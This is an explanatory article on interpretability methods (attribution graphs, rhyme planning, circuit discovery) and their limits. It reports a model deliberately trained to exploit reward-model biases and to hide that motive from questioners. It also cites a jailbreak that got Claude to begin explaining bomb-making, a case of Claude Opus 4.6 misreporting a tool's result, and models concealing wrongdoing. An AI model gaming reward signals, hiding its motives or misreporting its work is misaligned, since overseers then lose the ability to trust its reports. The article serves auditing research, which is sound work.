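On the French prompt, a few heads carried the links from "small" to "large". "Opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side both raised these heads' scores. Suppressing the "opposite" features made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. This directly supports the dotted line, at least in French.

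Evidence from another model also supports the idea of a head that turns words into their opposites. The blog post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports a head in Pythia-1b, a small open model, that maps words to their antonyms a little over 60% of the time. Some of the misses are reasonable answers, such as "soft" for "loud" where the test expected "quiet".

For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found heads that tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. They confirmed this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. Tracing attention helped explain how the model chose an option, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers could trace the "correct answer" features back only as far as features for 1945 and for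 the end of the war. Error nodes, which arise because the features are imperfect, hid the rest.

A token's score also doesn't fully explain its attention weight, because the weight depends on the other tokens' scores too. Suppose the scores for options A, B and C are 1, 3 and 1. The usual conversion, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, gives B a weight of 79%. If A's score rises to 3, B's weight falls to 47%, although B's own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues' method includes the scores for all positions, but it can't automatically identify which other tokens matter.

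In one of the new cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red, and the difference comes from attention. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. In both cases, features on "banana" fed the features that led to the answer, and the small differences between those inputs didn't explain the different answers. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the one in the question. Steering a single "red" feature up and a single "yellow" feature down on the query side was enough to change "Yes" to "No". A diagram with frozen attention would show an arrow from "banana" in both cases but wouldn't explain why the arrows lead to different answers.

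#### Replacing the attention layers

Another approach gives attention its own nodes. OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University in Shanghai, builds what it calls complete replacement models, which replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs with sparse, more readable components. Each attention component has its own attention pattern and carries a single number from one position to another. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. For each attention node, the site lists the query-side and key-side features that contribute most to its attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows a version of the Dallas graph made this way.

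*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how readable these components are. Three chess players rated how consistent the positions that activate a feature were, from 1 to 5. Attention features averaged 3.73, transcoder features 4.15 and the model's own neurons 2.05. The players didn't see which squares the attention features drew on, and seeing them would have made those features easier to interpret. So attention nodes seem to be about as easy to label as the features analysts already group, or slightly harder. They still need grouping, and the chess researchers sorted theirs into supernodes before drawing them.

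Researchers can also simplify a model's attention before tracing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that leaves most of GPT-2's attention connections with no effect. Across ten pruned graphs, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution that passes through attention. These graphs are easier to read, but they explain the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

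The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes circuit tracing with frozen attention. Anyone reading a summary diagram therefore needs to know which kind of graph it came from, since a missing arrow may mean only that the method couldn't have found one.

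## Planning a rhyme: from one chosen poem to a general claim

Researchers choose a prompt before they group features or draw a diagram. That choice is also a simplification, and the interactive graphs don't help readers check it because they cover only the chosen prompts. A poem about a rabbit is a good case for studying the effects of this choice, since several groups have looked for the same mechanism in other poems and other models.

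Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and settling on a rhyme only at the last word. But the graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the second line had begun. Features active on "it" fed features for words that rhyme with that sound, which in turn fed features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". In a separate graph, for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons. In short, the model holds candidate rhymes at the line break and writes towards one of them.

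This version leaves out other features in the graph that promote words with an "ab" sound, to match "grab", and a late feature that makes "rabbit" less likely, much as one did with "Austin". Neither omission weakens the claim that the planned ending affects the words before it.

The experiments support that claim well. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model dropped the comparison from the middle of the line and described the hunger as "a powerful habit". At each token in turn, they also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from another poem. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

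### What the percentages measure

One of the 25 poems begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model's own second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. The injected feature can evidently determine the last word even when that breaks the rhyme, and the model finds words that lead up to it. This is good evidence of a general ability to write towards a word. It doesn't show how the model wrote the original lines, though, because the test could have come out the same if the model had improvised all 25. The published successes for "rabbit" also include a line ending in "a timid hare", so the success count may be a little high.

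The 70% is one of three figures that bear on how far the rabbit story generalises, and each has a different denominator.

| Figure | Out of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | Prompts of all kinds that the researchers tried | Graphs that gave satisfying insight |
| About half | Poems they investigated | Poems with features for a planned word |
| 70% | Injections into 25 random poems | Lines that ended in the injected word |

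None of these is the share of poems in which Claude plans its rhymes. A reader of Anthropic's public summary could easily assume the share is high, because the summary introduces the finding with a general question, "Does Claude plan its rhymes?", and this one couplet.

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that they neither preregistered their hypotheses nor made blinded comparisons. As with Dallas, this bias doesn't weaken the claim that the mechanism exists. The researchers had also expected the opposite result, so they can hardly have picked the poem to fit the story.

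The bias matters for claims about what is typical, because the published cases probably make the model's mechanisms look tidier than they usually are. A computation that runs through a few clear features is easier to trace and describe than one spread over hundreds of obscure ones, so the prompts that gave no insight may tend to involve messier mechanisms.

### A missing feature or a missing plan

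Lindsey and colleagues give two possible reasons why they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems. The transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words, or the model may not always plan. Suppose that the model plans in a fraction p of poems, and that the transcoder has a recognisable feature for the planned word in a fraction d of those. If every such feature belongs to a real plan, then

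p × d ≈ 0.5.

Planning would show up in half of the poems examined if the model planned every time and the transcoder captured half of the plans (p = 1, d = 0.5), or if the model planned half the time and the transcoder captured every plan (p = 0.5, d = 1). Examining more poems in the same way would make the estimate of this rate more precise but wouldn't separate p from d.

p could also be below 0.5, because a feature can be active without affecting the output. In the rabbit poem, suppressing the active features showed that the model used them. For the other poems, the researchers report injecting features, but not whether suppressing the already active ones changed the line.

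The first close comparison with another model left the same ambiguity. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They count a model as planning a later word if an earlier feature meets two conditions. The feature must promote that word, and suppressing it must remove the word from the output and change both the next token and at least one token in between. No feature met both conditions. Features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last step, where the circuit combined features for sounds with features for compulsion, such as "had to". Their working hypothesis is that Gemma improvised. But their first condition would miss a plan held in features that don't directly promote the planned word, so the result doesn't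 fully rule out planning.

The researchers also applied the test to 60 short programming problems that the model had solved. In one, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active several tokens before the "1" appeared. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed.

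The method found planning in 13 problems and improvisation in 11. It left the other 36 unclassified, in some cases because the later token was already in the prompt or because suppression turned the output into nonsense. Planning therefore accounts for 54% of the classified problems, but its share of all 60 could be from 22% to 82%, depending on how many of the other 36 involved planning. Applying the 54% to all 60 assumes that the unclassified problems resemble the classified ones.

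### Twenty-three models and two definitions

Changing the model's whole internal state toward a different rhyme avoids depending on individual features. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) did this in *What's the plan?* with 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,050 first lines, divided equally among ten rhyme families such as "-ight" and "-ing". For each of 20 pairs of families, they averaged the model's internal state over lines with each rhyme, subtracted one average from the other, and added the result to the internal state at a single token while the model wrote the next line. They kept the layer and position where this worked best.

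In nearly all the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did. To test whether the rest of the line prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, that word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal, at least in models with 1 billion or more parameters.

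The rabbit story is a stronger claim than this in two respects. First, it places the plan at the line break, but in most of these models the intervention worked only on the last word of the first line. Changing that word's representation may just give the model a different word to rhyme with, which the model could look up when it needs the rhyme. Intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Second, the rabbit story is about a particular word, whereas these tests are about a family of rhymes. When Maar and colleagues tried to make the model end a line with "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, the probability changed by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B.

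Even in Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme can come from either the line break or the last word of the first line. When the researchers blocked attention to one of them, the model still rhymed well. It rhymed badly only when they blocked both. A diagram with a single arrow from the line break would leave out the path from the last word.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reached a much less favourable verdict on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, although Qwen3 models are also among the 23. Ameisen was the lead author of Anthropic's methods paper, so this is not a dispute between supporters and opponents of attribution graphs. Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as a plan only if it causes the later word and also shapes the text in between so that the word fits.

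The researchers collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models, features that detect the approaching end of a line caused the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line. When they suppressed the features for that sound and amplified those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without intervention, the best model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

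The words in between did not seem to lead up to the new rhyme. With the intervention still in place, the models produced that rhyme equally often whether they were finishing the line written under steering or their original line. A small minority of couplets had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before "in the night". The researchers see these as signs of planning over a short phrase.

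The two studies disagree partly because their tests differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second could point to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, so the wording may have added little. Whether language models plan their rhymes depends on which kind of planning one means.

### Information that is present but unused

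In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguished what a model represents at the line break from what it uses. They studied models of up to 70 billion parameters, training simple classifiers to predict the rhyming word from the internal state at each position. In the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models, the classifiers did clearly better at the line break than one token later.

They then replaced the state at one position, in every layer, with the state from a poem that had a different rhyme. This technique is called activation patching. The table gives the share of new lines that took the other poem's rhyme.

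| Model | State replaced at the rhyme word | State replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B made substantial use of the information at the line break. Its figure was 67%, and the next highest was 7%. Each percentage comes from only five pairs of poems, with 20 lines per pair, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

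Patching needs no features, so it also helps distinguish a missing feature from a missing plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, used it after many feature-based tests on four small models. In one set-up with Gemma 2 2B, a word injected at the line break became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line's rhyme didn't change to match it. Jacopin then replaced the whole state at the line break with one from a poem that was identical except for the word to be rhymed. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

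An incomplete transcoder can't explain that result. Jacopin still describes planning at the line break as "not recovered" rather than refuted, because the models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can't run the same test on Claude, since Anthropic hasn't released its weights. The original finding about Claude therefore stands, but the evidence from open models counts against treating it as the usual way language models rhyme.

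### One task, several mechanisms

Even within one model and one task, a well-chosen example can misrepresent the others. Hanna and Ameisen also studied the choice between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has features for "accountant" that lead it to write "an". Setting such features to zero made the model worse at producing "an" but had almost no effect when the right word was "a", probably because "a" is far more common and the model can often get it right without planning ahead. A graph for "accountant" would therefore accurately show planning in that sentence, but not represent most sentences of the same form.

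Averaging over many examples doesn't solve this problem. In the usual search for a circuit, meaning a small part of the model that can do the task alone, researchers score each connection's importance on every example, average the scores and keep the highest-ranked connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the examples involve different mechanisms. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

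(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the margin by which the correct answer beats a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the model with every component disrupted. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

They combined addition problems with questions such as which object is in box D. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. Yet a single circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, matching the addition circuit (0.92) and beating the box circuit (0.60) on their own tasks. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. The mixed circuit was largely two mechanisms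 put together, which could not be seen from its high scores.

The same can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject of four standard tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. A circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

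A failed transfer doesn't necessarily mean that two mechanisms are entirely separate, since one circuit may contain most of the other. Some tasks also showed no problem, and every pair of variants for completing a repeated sequence worked in both directions. But the 86 one-way results show that the choice of example matters, because an analyst's account may cover both variants or only one, depending on which variant they start from.

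An attribution graph doesn't average mechanisms together, but treating its prompt as representative of the task brings back the risk of conflating them. As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting examples by which connections matter on each, then looking for a separate circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, because similar importance scores don't guarantee the same mechanism.

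### What a fair sample would record

For a claim about how often Claude plans its rhymes, researchers would first define the poems they mean and draw a random sample before tracing any of them. They would then report an outcome for every poem, including the failures. The rhyme studies suggest at least five:

- The model used a plan, and suppressing it changed the line.
- The graph contained features for a planned word, but suppressing them changed nothing.
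- The researchers found a different mechanism.
- The graph was unreadable or had no relevant features.
- The intervention produced nonsense.

With these counts, a reader could work out the lowest and highest possible rates of planning, as with the 60 programming problems. Testing the same poems with a method that doesn't rely on features, such as patching, would narrow the range, and Anthropic could do this for Claude. If patching reveals plans in 40 poems and the transcoder has features for the plans in 20 of them, d is about one half, and the researchers can estimate how many plans the graphs miss.

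The record should also include every position, layer and strength the researchers tried, since picking the best attempt can exaggerate a result, as it did in the swaps between US states. Jacopin found that replacing a single injected feature increased an effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability. Even then, the word's probability was only 0.9%, so researchers should report the actual probability alongside the ratio. Injecting random features in the same way would show how much any strong intervention changes the output.

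Researchers should also decide in advance what counts as a success. In one of Jacopin's tests, the result depended on which lines were counted. The number of lines ending in the target rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, which alone looks like weak evidence of planning. But the injected word often appeared at the start of the line, and sometimes again at the end. Among lines that didn't contain it, the count fell from 20 to 0. Jacopin registered the original rule before the experiment and reports the recount as exploratory, so readers can tell which rule was chosen in advance.

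All this takes far more work than a single case study. At Birardi's estimate of two hours per graph, 100 poems would take 200 hours before any experiments, although automatic methods can now search over 1,000 prompts. A smaller random sample would still be useful. If researchers traced 20 poems and confirmed a plan in 10, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 70%. That range is wide, but it would describe poems chosen at random rather than for their clarity.

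## A model with a hidden goal: when the suspected path is the weaker one

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model whose hidden goal they already knew. Marks and colleagues had trained this version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. Lindsey and colleagues traced three of the model's odd answers. The hidden goal contributed to all three, but other paths contributed more to one of them.

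### The goal and its features

For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues invented a study in which Oxford University researchers found that reward models favour certain habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. They first trained the model on fictional documents about 52 of these biases. They then trained it to act on 47 of them in conversations and held back the other five. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its motives when asked.

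The model also began to act on the held-out biases and on new ones it read about in a prompt, so it had evidently learned something more general than 47 separate biases.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features for this model, using ordinary text and the fictional documents but no conversations. In that text, one feature was active almost only where the invented study or its biases came up. They then tested this feature on 100 short questions and statements. It was active on all 100 when they formatted the text as a conversation between a human and an assistant, but on only one without that formatting. That one was a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems. The researchers conclude that training tied the idea of the biases to the assistant character, so the model represents the biases in every conversation.

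This striking finding doesn't depend on grouping or pruning. But when a feature is always active in conversations, an auditor can't tell from its activity which answers the goal affected, and has to trace the feature's effects to find out.

Lindsey and colleagues found five more features that seemed related to the biases, though the texts that activated these most were harder to interpret. They chose the features partly because they received strong input from the first feature and partly because they promote words tied to particular biases, such as encouraging people to vote or call 9-1-1. The "reward model bias" group therefore seems to mix a general idea with features for specific pieces of advice. If suppressing the group stops the model from mentioning 9-1-1, some of the effect may come from losing a feature that promotes those words, regardless of the model's motive.

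### A poem, a list of law schools and a soup

When asked for a one-line poem, the model wrote one and then added a rhyming verse about the pleasure of writing it. Adding such a verse was one of the held-back biases, so training had never directly rewarded it. In the graph for "And", the first word of the addition, the bias features and a set of poetry features together activate features for adding a note to a finished text.

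When asked for some top law schools, the model listed five and then changed the subject. In 50 samples that continued from the end of the list, the model advised the user to call 9-1-1 if they witness a crime 42% of the time, and urged the user to vote 56% of the time. The model had been trained to show the voting bias, while the 9-1-1 bias was held out from that training. Here the bias features combine with features for law to activate features for reporting things to the authorities, for voting, and for phrases such as "by the way".

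The third question was which ingredient is best in a soup, and the model answered "Chocolate", a habit that training had directly rewarded. In the graph, the bias features promote "chocolate" both directly and through features for baking ingredients, but the researchers call this pathway "quite weak". Several stronger pathways bypass the bias features and run through others, such as those for herbs and aromatics, that are active in recipes without chocolate but still promote "chocolate" directly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training built in a bias towards mentioning chocolate whenever recipes come up, alongside the general circuit for pleasing reward models.

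They then suppressed the bias features in each case:

| Behaviour | Directly rewarded in training? | Normal probability | With bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse about the poem | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advice to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advice to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| "Chocolate" in soup | Yes | 49% | The answer changes to "vegetables" |

In the poem test, the probability that the model ended its turn after the poem rose from 23% to 73%. In the law-school test, three of the four other groups in the diagram fell to a tenth of their normal activity or less. Both results fit the graphs well, but each graph explains only the first word of the addition, while the percentages are based on what the model went on to write.

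All three cases look alike if you read only the last column. If an auditor suspected the hidden goal, suppressed its features and saw "chocolate" disappear, they could easily report that the model recommends chocolate in order to score well with the reward model.

### How a weak path can flip an answer

The two findings about chocolate are compatible because, as in the Dallas swap, a negative factor does more than switch the features off. A model's preference between two words depends on the gap between their scores, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. "Chocolate" had 49% and "vegetables" 11%, so the gap was

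ln(0.49 / 0.11) ≈ 1.49.

Suppose that the bias features contribute an amount c to this gap, and that the effect of suppressing them is proportional to the change in their activity. Multiplying their activity by −k then leaves a gap of

1.49 − (1 + k)c.

At a factor of −10, which the researchers used for the poem and the law schools, the gap closes once c reaches 1.49 / 11, or about 0.14. A path that supplied 9% of the model's preference for chocolate could therefore flip the answer. At a factor of −3, it would have to supply 25%. Setting the features in the 9% case to zero would reduce the gap to 1.36, and the model would still be almost four times as likely to say "chocolate" as "vegetables".

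These figures don't estimate the real share of the bias path, which the researchers don't give. They show only how small it could be.

The same doubt applies to the poem. A fall from 48% to 12% changes the log-odds by about 1.9. Under the proportional assumption, setting the bias features to zero would produce an eleventh of that change and lower the probability only to about 44%. The assumption may well be wrong here, because a later feature that has already reached zero can't fall any further, so much weaker suppression might have had nearly the full effect. The bias features' ordinary contribution could therefore be anything from minor to dominant. But the graph shows them contributing to the main path to the added verse, and the researchers report no stronger path, whereas they do for chocolate.

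### What the hidden goal leaves unexplained

An explanation that named only the hidden goal would give people wrong expectations about the soup. A developer might retrain the model until the bias features no longer became active in conversations, and expect it to stop adding chocolate too. But the stronger paths start from ordinary recipe features, which the retraining might not change, so the model might stop writing odd verses but still produce odd recipes.

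Another test is to have the model complete a recipe in plain text. The main bias feature is almost never active outside conversations, so if the goal were the whole explanation, the model should show no special preference for chocolate. If recipe features promote chocolate by themselves, the preference could still appear.

The mistake also affects what the auditor concludes about the model's character. The chocolate answer is poor evidence of a general motive because training rewarded that habit, and the habit alone could explain most of the answer. The verse about the poem is much better evidence because nothing in training rewarded it. An auditor who treated all three answers as equally good examples of the goal would overstate the evidence for it.

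Dismissing the chocolate as a mere habit would be just as wrong. The bias features do influence that answer, and anyone who ignored them would miss the mechanism that produces the untrained behaviours.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

An auditor with a graph like these could claim that the suspected path exists, that it is the main cause of the answer, or that no other path matters. Readers who accept one of these claims easily accept the next, because a drawing with one prominent arrow seems to illustrate all three.

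To show that a path exists, the auditor needs a chain of links in the graph and an intervention in the original model that changes the output as the chain predicts. All three hidden-goal cases have both. A control would make them more convincing, because heavy suppression can disrupt behaviour for other reasons, as random features did in the swaps between US states. A good control here would suppress the same number of unrelated features that are also active in every conversation. A summary diagram published with such an experiment can support the claim that the path exists for that prompt, and leaving out other paths doesn't weaken that claim.

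To call the suspected path the main cause, an auditor has to compare it with the other large paths. The auditor first has to say what the answer is being compared with, because the features that favour "chocolate" over "vegetables" may differ from those that favour naming any food at all. The auditor should then measure every large path in the same way, including the share that comes from error nodes, and use comparable interventions on each. Setting a group of features to zero tests its contribution more directly than reversing it at ten times its strength. The auditor should also set the groups to zero together, because one path may compensate when another is switched off.

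A diagram could support this claim if it gave the size of each path and the share of influence it left out. The caption of the chocolate diagram mentions both the direct habit and the route through the bias features, which is better than showing a single chain. But the researchers explain in their text, not in the caption, that the route through the bias features is weaker.

A summary diagram can't show that nothing else matters, because a missing arrow may mean only that the method or the analyst left the path out. To show this, the auditor would need a full graph with little error and an account of attention. It would also help to test whether the behaviour disappears when only the named path is turned off, and whether it survives when everything else that might cause it is replaced with neutral activity. Even then, the result would cover only the prompts tested.

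Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and avoid claiming that a path is absent. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out a sum involving the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none, and gave an answer. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, so the model seems to have guessed. But saying that it only guessed would mean that no path performed a calculation, and the researchers say they can't rule out one that their method misses. The model might, for example, favour certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1.

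Freezing attention during an experiment can change an audit's conclusion. In another case, a user got Claude 3.5 Haiku to spell out "BOMB" from the first letters of four words and explain how to make one. The model began to comply, then started a new sentence with "However" and refused. In the graph, the switch to refusing traced partly to features for the start of a sentence. When the researchers set those features to zero with attention frozen, the model mostly stopped saying "However" and refused outright. When they let attention respond, the model went on complying. An auditor who ran only the frozen version would conclude that the features affect the wording of the refusal, and would miss that whether the model refuses depends on them when attention can respond.

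### What the analysts already knew

The hidden-goal study was not a blind test, because Lindsey and colleagues knew the goal, the list of biases and which ones training had rewarded. They chose prompts that brought out the odd behaviour. They could recognise a feature for the invented Oxford study because they already knew about it. They had also trained the transcoder on the fictional documents, which made it more likely to learn such a feature.

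That is a sensible way to test whether a method can trace a known goal, but it provides much less evidence about how often the method would find an unknown one. The researchers say it is an open question whether they could identify subtler goals that no particular set of training documents describes. Their study of motivated reasoning, in which the model worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested, had the same limitation. They note that they began it with a clear guess about the result.

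Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate the same model without knowing its goal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released an open copy of the model for testing auditing methods, so outsiders can now attempt something similar. An auditor who didn't know about the biases could trace the chocolate answer and write down the suspected cause and the size of its share before looking at the training records.

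Prior knowledge matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an audit would detect such a goal a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result the chance is

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%.

With a detection rate of 90%, it would fall to about 1.1%. We can't estimate the true detection rate from a case in which the analysts knew what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without using numbers. They say there is a very significant likelihood that their present method would miss the computation that matters for safety, and that a failure to find problems should change an assessment only modestly.

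### Attribution graphs in system cards

Anthropic has since used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report that accompanied the model, describes a test in which a software tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the investigators asked whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

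The attribution graph suggested that two mechanisms were competing. One attended to the tool's result and promoted 492, while the other attended to an answer the model had already calculated while processing the question. The second mechanism was stronger. Anthropic concludes that the corrected number came from this earlier calculation rather than from intentional deception.

Unlike a story about a single chain, this account includes the losing path, and both paths are needed to explain the mistake. However, the evidence for them is weaker than in the hidden-goal study. Anthropic shows the graph as a schematic, without a completeness score or an intervention to test it.

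The existence of the two paths also doesn't establish the reassuring part of the conclusion. The graph shows where 491 came from, but to rule out deception, the investigators would also have to know why the model relied on its own number when the sentence was about the tool's. Something related to concealment could in principle have directed its attention to its own number. The investigators could suppress the deception features before the answer and see whether the model still reported 491. Or they could use a problem too hard for the model to solve while reading. If the innocent explanation is right, the model should then report the tool's number faithfully.

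Anthropic's follow-up found that deception features became active after the model had written 491. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal state in words, also described the answer as deceptive. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model took the number from its earlier work and then recognised that the report was misleading. The deception features can't have caused a number the model had already written, but an investigator who pooled all the activity in the transcript might have concluded that they did.

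Some of the interpretability evidence in later reports doesn't come from attribution graphs. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes features for concealment and strategic manipulation that became active when early versions covered up wrongdoing. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI used attribution to look for the features behind undesirable answers. An active concealment feature is evidence of what the model represents, but its activity doesn't establish that it caused the cover-up, as the always-active bias feature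 shows.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested how well evidence from internal activity answers that kind of question. They collected unexpected behaviours from language models, edited the prompts and measured whether each behaviour changed over 30 responses. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted the effect of each edit. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools that read the studied model's activity. None of the tools improved the predictions.

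Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution graphs, but their explanation of the failure gives some reason to think that graphs might do better. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. An attribution graph at least proposes such links. They still need testing, which an auditor can do by editing the prompt, without freezing attention or choosing layers. In the soup example, an auditor could ask the same question outside a conversation, or compare recipes with questions where the trained habits don't apply.

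The study also explains why audits tend to imply stronger claims than they state. An audit that says a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate is describing a belief. This reassures people only if they also assume that the model would have held back had it thought the bypass illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, say that causal claims based on such tools should count only as suggestive evidence until someone tests them by intervention. They add that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with what a careful reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed.

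## Grouping by machine: what automation fixes and what it leaves to choice

Grouping features by hand leaves room for judgement, whereas a program at least applies the same rule every time. Two systems published in 2026 show how much of that judgement a program removes. One groups neurons by measuring what drives them and what they promote, and the other has a language model sort written descriptions of features.

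The Dallas question illustrates the job they automate. Arora and colleagues traced it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and found 257 influential neurons. By hand, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though one of the two neurons in their "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. The match between the two models is less striking than they say. The model and the units of analysis were different, but they already knew the six groups and had 257 neurons to choose from.

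### Grouping neurons by cause and effect

The same four researchers then automated the grouping in *ADAG*. On each prompt, their program makes two lists for every neuron. The first gives the share of the neuron's activity that comes from each word of the prompt. The second gives how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each of the five most likely next words.

To compare neurons i and j on one prompt, the program computes the cosine similarity of their first lists and of their second lists. A cosine of 1 means that two lists point the same way, and −1 means that they are opposites. The program sets negative values to zero. If a is the result for the inputs and b the result for the outputs, the similarity on that prompt is their harmonic mean:

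s_ij = 2ab / (a + b).

The overall similarity S_ij is the average of s_ij over all prompts on which both neurons survived pruning, or zero if there are none. Two neurons count as similar if the same parts of the prompt drive them and they favour the same answers. The harmonic mean is high only when both conditions hold. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.55, but the harmonic mean is 0.18.

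Take two neurons, P and Q, that both get their input mainly from "Dallas" but have opposite effects on the scores of two possible answers:

| | "Austin" | "Texas" |
|---|---|---|
| P | +3 | −1 |
| Q | −3 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

P and Q have matching input lists, so a = 1. Their output lists are exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, so b = 0 and the similarity is 0. A method that compared only inputs would group them together. Their effects cancel on this prompt, so anyone who described the group by its average effect would conclude that it does nothing, and switching off the whole group would seem to confirm this. Yet switching off P alone would lower the score for "Austin" by 4 relative to "Texas", which divides the odds of "Austin" over "Texas" by about 55. Switching off Q alone would multiply those odds by about 55.

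Keeping opposed neurons in separate groups protects the labels as well as the arrows, because the program averages the members' lists before a language model describes each group.

The protection is incomplete because S_ij is an average over prompts. If P and Q opposed each other on the Dallas prompt but had a similarity of 0.9 on the Oakland prompt, their overall similarity would be 0.45. They could end up in the same group, and the diagram would no longer show their conflict on the Dallas prompt.

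### Choosing what makes a good group

The program groups the neurons by spectral clustering, which treats them as a network and cuts it where the connections are weak. The researchers set three standards for the groups: members should play similar roles, no single group should contain most of the neurons, and no group should mix opposing effects.

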